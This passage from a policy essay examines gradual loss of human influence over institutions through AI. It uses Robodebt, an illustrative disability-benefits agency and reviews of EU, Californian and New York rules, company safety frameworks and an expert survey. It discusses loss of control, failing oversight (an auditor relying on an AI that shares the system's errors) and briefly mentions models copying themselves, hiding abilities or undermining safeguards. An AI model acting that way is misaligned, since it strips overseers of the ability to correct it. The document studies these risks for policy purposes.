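The signal and the authority were present in both cases. By January 2017, Robodebt was widely reported in Australia, and a minister could have stopped it then. The cases differed most in the cost field. The education secretary could replace the algorithm's grades with predictions already on file, and no budget depended on keeping the algorithm's grades. DHS would have had to check people's earnings fortnight by fortnight, which takes staff and time and would have reduced the savings the government had promised.

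The deadline also helped. A pupil who lost a university place in August might have to wait a year for another, so the government couldn't easily spend months on a review. Correcting an unlawful debt is easier to put off, because the debt will still be unlawful a year later.

With only two cases, we can't separate these causes from everything else that differed. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, while DHS sent its letters to one person at a time. Pupils had sympathetic parents and teachers, while welfare recipients faced politicians who blurred the line between fraud and honest mistakes. A third case, in which stopping was cheap but the people harmed had little public sympathy, would help show whether cost or sympathy mattered more.

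The correction in England also did harm. The share of A-levels given one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had to ask students to wait a year. This is a reason to record the harm a correction does even when it works.

### One claim about the state, rewritten

Kulveit and colleagues write that when AI takes over the work of government departments, its decisions may be "too complex for meaningful human review", and that any review may depend on more AI. Oversight boards would still exist but might struggle to have any effect. The claim covers every kind of official decision, and nobody could test it as it stands.

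The version below applies it to disability benefits and uses a learned system, which gets its rules from past data instead of from a programmer. All the details are illustrative.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Deployer | A national benefits agency. Its head can withdraw the system at 30 days' notice, and the finance ministry gains 60 million a year in lower staff costs |
| Decision domain | Whether people on disability benefits still qualify at their yearly review. The system makes 400,000 decisions a year and ends payments in 40,000 cases |
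| Loss | 9,000 people a year lose payments to which they are entitled. The agency can pay the money back later, but not undo an eviction |
| Counter-evidence | Independent staff recheck 1,000 ended claims, chosen at random, three months after each decision. They find that the agency has already reversed at least 80% of the wrong ones |

Four corrections should work, and the account gives a reason why each one fails:

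| Correction | Signal, authority and deadline | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reads the system's explanation | The caseworker can overrule the decision before payments stop | No signal: the explanation sounds reasonable but doesn't match what actually produced the decision |
| A claimant appeals to a tribunal | The tribunal can reverse that one decision within eight months | Too late: the agency has retrained the system twice by then, so the ruling concerns a version no longer in use |
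| The national auditor examines the decisions | The auditor can report to parliament once a year | No signal: there are too many files to read, so the auditor uses another AI system, which learned from the same past decisions and makes the same mistakes |
| The head of the agency withdraws the system | The head can do this at any time | Too costly: 3,000 of the 4,000 caseworkers have left, and it would take 18 months to train new ones |

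By the conjunction rule, the rewritten claim is much less likely to be true than the original, but people can act on it and test it. The agency could keep more caseworkers, and the auditor could have staff check a few hundred files by hand before looking at any AI system's conclusions. A researcher could run the recheck. With the numbers above, about 225 of the 1,000 claims would be wrong, and finding that the agency had already corrected 180 of them would cast serious doubt on the account.

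The recheck also provides an outside reference point for measuring human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues say many social systems lack. The reference point is the judgement of trained staff who apply the same law without seeing the system's answer. They will sometimes be wrong, so two of them should examine each file separately.

If the recheck counted against the account, the general claim could still be true, because the account covers only one agency. The claim would be harder to defend if similar accounts failed for 20 agencies that had used learned systems for years.

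### What a learned system adds

Much of Robodebt was an ordinary administrative failure. Officials avoided bad news, and the rule was simple enough to apply with a calculator. A reader can test what AI adds to the rewritten account by replacing the learned system with a spreadsheet and checking which corrections would still fail.

The caseworker's check would probably work, because anyone who reads a spreadsheet's formula can tell why a payment stopped. The auditor's check would improve too, since finding a bad rule doesn't require reading 400,000 files. The tribunal would do somewhat better, because officials could see whether the next version of the formula still contained the fault. But the head of the agency would be no better off if the spreadsheet had allowed 3,000 people to leave. So AI makes the most difference to whether anyone gets a signal.

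Robodebt supports this, because tribunal members, lawyers and a compliance officer could all explain what was wrong with it, and recipients could refute a debt with payslips. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. For averaging, publishing one line of arithmetic would have been enough. An expert could learn much less from the millions of numbers inside a learned system, so the recommendation would also have to let experts test the system on sample cases.

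People harmed by a learned system may also find it harder to act together. Everyone with an averaged debt could point to the same mistake, which made a class action possible. A learned system may go wrong for one claimant because of a gap in her work history and for another because of the wording of a doctor's letter. A lawyer might need thousands of cases to show that the two errors had anything in common.

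The quality of a system also affects how difficult correction is. Robodebt's online system was so poor that DHS had to bring in more staff, who would have been available for other checks. An agency whose system handles most cases well has good reason to let such staff go.

AI could also make some corrections easier. A program that read every tribunal ruling could have sent the 8 March 2017 decision to DHS's lawyers the same day, but it would have done little about officials who preferred not to know. In both Robodebt and a future version with AI, whether signals are ignored or blocked depends mostly on people's incentives, and a new law may matter more than a better model. In March 2026, Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated government decisions in her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

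### What the fields cannot hold

The specification describes one deployer and one kind of decision. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about how institutions affect one another. For example, citizens might be given more power over the state to protect them from it. If AI systems increasingly shape what citizens believe, this also exposes the state more to whatever those systems promote. Giving the state more power over culture has the opposite drawback, since officials gain influence over how people understand the world.

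An analyst can represent some of this by linking several accounts. Suppose the benefits agency's account lists voters as a correction that fails because the news they read rarely covers wrongful refusals. A second account could have a news company as its deployer and the choice of stories as its decision domain. If a regulator fails to correct the company because the government has cut the regulator's staff, a third account would cover the government's budget decisions. The links show which failures depend on others, but not how strong each effect is or whether a small problem in one place would grow or fade as it passed through the rest.

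Culture is even harder to specify. The writer can enter "absent" for the deployer, but an account with "absent" in most fields isn't much better than the vague story it replaced.

Loss can also occur without any wrong decision. Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions could drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its instructions. All 400,000 benefit decisions might follow the law exactly, and 50 other agencies might do equally well, while the law becomes less generous to people whose work the state no longer needs.

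Robodebt was nearly an example of this. DSS told DHS in January 2015 that averaging would require a change in the law. If parliament had made that change, DHS could have raised the same debts against the same people. The tribunal, the Solicitor-General and the courts would have lost their main objection, because all of them judged the scheme by the law as it stood. Recipients would have had to rely mostly on public opinion and elections.

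An election is a poor fit for the corrections field. Voters have the authority to remove a government, but they choose between parties on hundreds of subjects at once, so the result rarely shows what they thought of one benefit rule. Testing this part of the structural claim requires evidence from many countries over decades. Researchers could compare how benefit laws change in states that get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and in those that get it from oil, then look for the same pattern wherever taxes on AI companies begin to replace taxes on work.

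## What laws and company safety policies ask a risk account to contain

The rewritten account of disability benefits starts with the agency that uses the system, but most recent rules on catastrophic AI risk apply to the company that builds the underlying model. A writer can therefore fill in every field and still describe decisions that the regulated company doesn't make.

### The European code

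The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply, but following it doesn't prove compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that neglects these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

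A company that signs the code has to do the following before it puts a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. Write scenarios for each risk.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, modelling the risk and estimating it.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and assess them again.

The code's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The definition doesn't mention an adversary, so it would cover both Christiano's story and a burglary. But the code specifies little about what a scenario must contain, requiring only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that scenarios should show how a risk could arise in real-world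 conditions. A company could do that without stating who should have stopped the harm and why they failed.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The benefits agency hasn't lost control in this sense, because its head can switch the system off at any time, even though the agency couldn't then decide 400,000 claims a year.

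The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control slightly differently, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. The agency doesn't fit the first part of this description, since somebody is still in charge of the system, but retraining caseworkers for 18 months is hardly a clear way to regain control. The report discusses threats to human autonomy separately, among systemic risks. An account of gradual loss of control could belong in either category, so its writer should specify whether people lose control of the AI system or of the institution that uses it.

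The code can also cover gradual accounts, because companies must look beyond the four compulsory risks for others that threaten health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that the examples include harm to democratic processes. Under the code, companies should also consider current adoption rates when they look for risks, and CSET lists the degree of human oversight among the sources of risk. A company that saw hundreds of agencies dismissing their caseworkers would have good reason to consider dependence on its model as a risk.

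The writer would still have to decide whether that dependence met the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Robodebt wouldn't qualify, because it needed only arithmetic. For a learned system, the earlier comparison with a spreadsheet can provide some evidence of whether the risk comes from the model's capabilities.

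A more serious difficulty is that the company has limited power to reduce the risk. The code applies to model providers, although they should consider the software and surroundings in which people will foreseeably use their models. The company could help design the agency's software so that caseworkers record their own decision before they see the model's. But it has no authority to make the agency keep 3,000 caseworkers or the national auditor read files by hand.

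So takeover by a misaligned model is always on the list, but each company decides whether to include gradual loss of influence. Someone who wanted to change this could take a specific account of that risk to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, because signatories must consider relevant information the office sends them. If the account identified the decisions, the missing signal and a way to check, the office would have something definite to send.

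### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The possible fine gives a company a reason to leave out any risk it doesn't know how to manage.

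The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
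- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Suppose an advanced model had raised the Robodebt debts. The Australian government wrongfully recovered A$746 million (less than US$1 billion) through hundreds of thousands of decisions over several years. A lawyer might argue that the launch of the scheme was a single incident, but would also have to show either that the model had evaded control, although the department ran the system as planned, or that sending unlawful debt notices amounted to extortion or theft, which usually requires intent.

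Deleting the words "single incident" from California's act would therefore not be enough to bring slow harms under it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 lacked those words. It covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, but only if the harm came from the same kinds of weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closer to California's. Under either approach, millions of lawful decisions could gradually remove people's influence without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

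### Laws about one kind of decision

Lawmakers can also regulate one kind of decision directly. In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The rule applies to the deployer and protects a person's judgement as a way to correct the AI. Nobody has to predict a catastrophe before the rule applies, and one wrongful dismissal is enough for a complaint.

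The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach by listing high-risk uses and requiring human oversight of them. The list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and judging whether an individual is creditworthy. Once the Act's duties for high-risk uses begin to apply, they should protect the claimants in the rewritten account. The bank in the earlier example might avoid most of these duties because its customers are businesses. A writer who had named only "financial decisions" as the domain would have missed this gap.

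An employer could still have a manager approve 500 dismissals in an afternoon and claim that a person made each decision. To discourage this, a regulator could give managers test cases in which the recommendation is clearly wrong and see how many they catch.

Laws like these are the easiest way for a gradual account to influence policy, because a legislature can deal with one domain at a time. But dealing with each domain separately leaves out the account's claim that institutions weaken together. A law about dismissals can't help people who never get hired, and a law about benefits doesn't change how much the state depends on taxes from workers.

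### What companies publish

In a December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as the standard. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also produced most of the research on risk modelling described earlier.

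On risk modelling, the range was from 4% for Magic and Naver to 41% for Meta. This score has three parts. Publishing risk models for every type of risk counts for 40%, the method for another 40%, and review by independent outsiders for 20%. Meta scored 50%, 39% and 25% on these parts:

0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 39 + 0.2 × 25 = 40.6

Meta came first because it commits to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome and publishes a scenario for each. In one of them, AI breaks into a large company's network without human help, although the company has installed every security update and uses two-factor authentication. The AI finds sensitive data and steals it or holds it to ransom, for much less than criminals charge for such services. This scenario is about as specific as the description of the online shop. xAI came second with 31%, partly for publishing five steps by which someone could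 use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. None of the 12 companies published a probability or severity for its risk models.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the researchers helped write the standard they applied, and SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, too late for the evaluation.

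Most companies monitor two to four types of risk, chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Some divide loss of control into narrower risks, such as a model copying itself, hiding its abilities or undermining safeguards. Stelling and colleagues do not list gradual loss of influence among the risks they found in the frameworks.

Cohere's policy excludes risks from autonomous AI, and Cohere gives as one reason that studies of them are "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". This is good evidence that vagueness can keep a risk out of a company's policy, but weaker evidence that a clearer account would get the risk included, since a company may also welcome a reason to avoid extra work.

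OpenAI and Meta give more definite conditions for including a risk. It has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI adds something to the existing danger), and either instantaneous or irremediable. An account of a gradual risk could meet the last condition, because irremediable harm qualifies however slowly it happens. The measurability condition is harder to meet. A writer could propose counting the caseworkers who can still decide claims without AI, but would also have to show that this number is evidence of how much influence people have.

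The thresholds in laws and company frameworks differ widely:

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident of a listed kind |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A weapon, or conduct that would be a crime |
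| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not limited to one kind of event |
| One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes | None given | "Widespread economic damage" | Fraud and scams on a large scale |

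Meta's entry is an exception to the focus on single events. Each scam may cost one person a few thousand dollars, and the damage is catastrophic only when added up over a great many scams. So a company can include harm that accumulates, at least when a criminal causes it. Stelling and colleagues' glossary also favours cases with an attacker, because it defines a threat scenario as an account of how "a threat actor" could use AI to cause harm. A good scenario without an attacker might therefore get no credit.

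Companies also have few procedures for finding risks that aren't on their lists. Nine of the 12 scored 0% for committing to look for unknown risks before release, and the others scored at most 10%. Meta did better on adding new types of risk after release. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, and no single model would carry out a gradual failure.

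### A survey of 272 experts

A regulator could ask specialists which risks deserve a scenario. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

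For each of 24 risks in their own fields, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each level was over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts scored each risk once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

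Loss of human agency and autonomy is one of the 24 risks, but it was not among the five that experts considered most severe under business as usual. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, all 24 had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 5%, and only five others exceeded 10%, so loss of agency and autonomy was between 5% and 10%. Two of those five are close to what the gradual accounts describe. One is the centralisation of power, at 18% under business as usual and 11% with such efforts. The other is inequality and unemployment, also at 11% with such efforts.

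The higher figure for centralised power fits Davidson's view that a few people are more likely to gain control than everyone is to lose it. But the experts gave estimates for categories, and they may have imagined different pathways to the same level of harm. Saeri and colleagues also warn that catastrophic thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. A thirty-year decline could be well under way in 2030 without having caused a catastrophe yet.

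The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks.

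This supports rules that focus on developers less than it seems to, because the survey combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. For the benefits agency, the answers differ. The developer contributes by supplying a model whose explanations don't match its reasons. The head of the agency is able to keep enough caseworkers, and parliament arguably ought to require it. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that technical safeguards on models can't resolve risks that come from market structure and the distribution of wealth. They assign these risks to competition policy, labour protections and other government measures.

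### Single events and running totals

The best argument for event-based thresholds is that governments can enforce them. If a break-in causes more than $1 billion in damage, investigators can often trace it to one company's model and use its date to check whether the company reported it promptly. A definite threshold also protects companies from officials who might call any unwelcome social change a catastrophe. Without one, a company could hardly know whether it was obeying the law, especially if 20 companies' models had each contributed a little to the same rise in unemployment.

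But a threshold also encourages companies to focus on harms that could cross it. Suppose each of the 9,000 people in the rewritten account loses $6,000 a year in benefits. One agency's mistakes would then cost $54 million a year, and those of 20 such agencies would cost $1.08 billion, yet no single incident would cross the $1 billion threshold. Noticing the losses late may do even more harm than undercounting them, because the agencies may by then have lost the staff they would need to correct the mistakes.

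Governments already enforce some limits on harm that accumulates. Employers whose staff work with radiation must keep each worker's total yearly dose below a legal limit, even if no single exposure would make anyone ill. The limit works because each worker's employer is responsible and a badge can measure the dose.

A similar limit could apply to the benefits agency. If the independent recheck found that more than 5% of decisions to end claims were wrong and still uncorrected after three months, the agency would have to stop ending payments until a caseworker had examined each claim without seeing the system's answer. The rule has a number, a deadline and a responsible organisation, the same features that make an event-based threshold enforceable.

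Such a rule would be much harder to write for a whole society. A government could publish the share of public decisions that officials can still make without AI, but if that share fell from 80% to 30% over ten years, no single agency would have broken the law.
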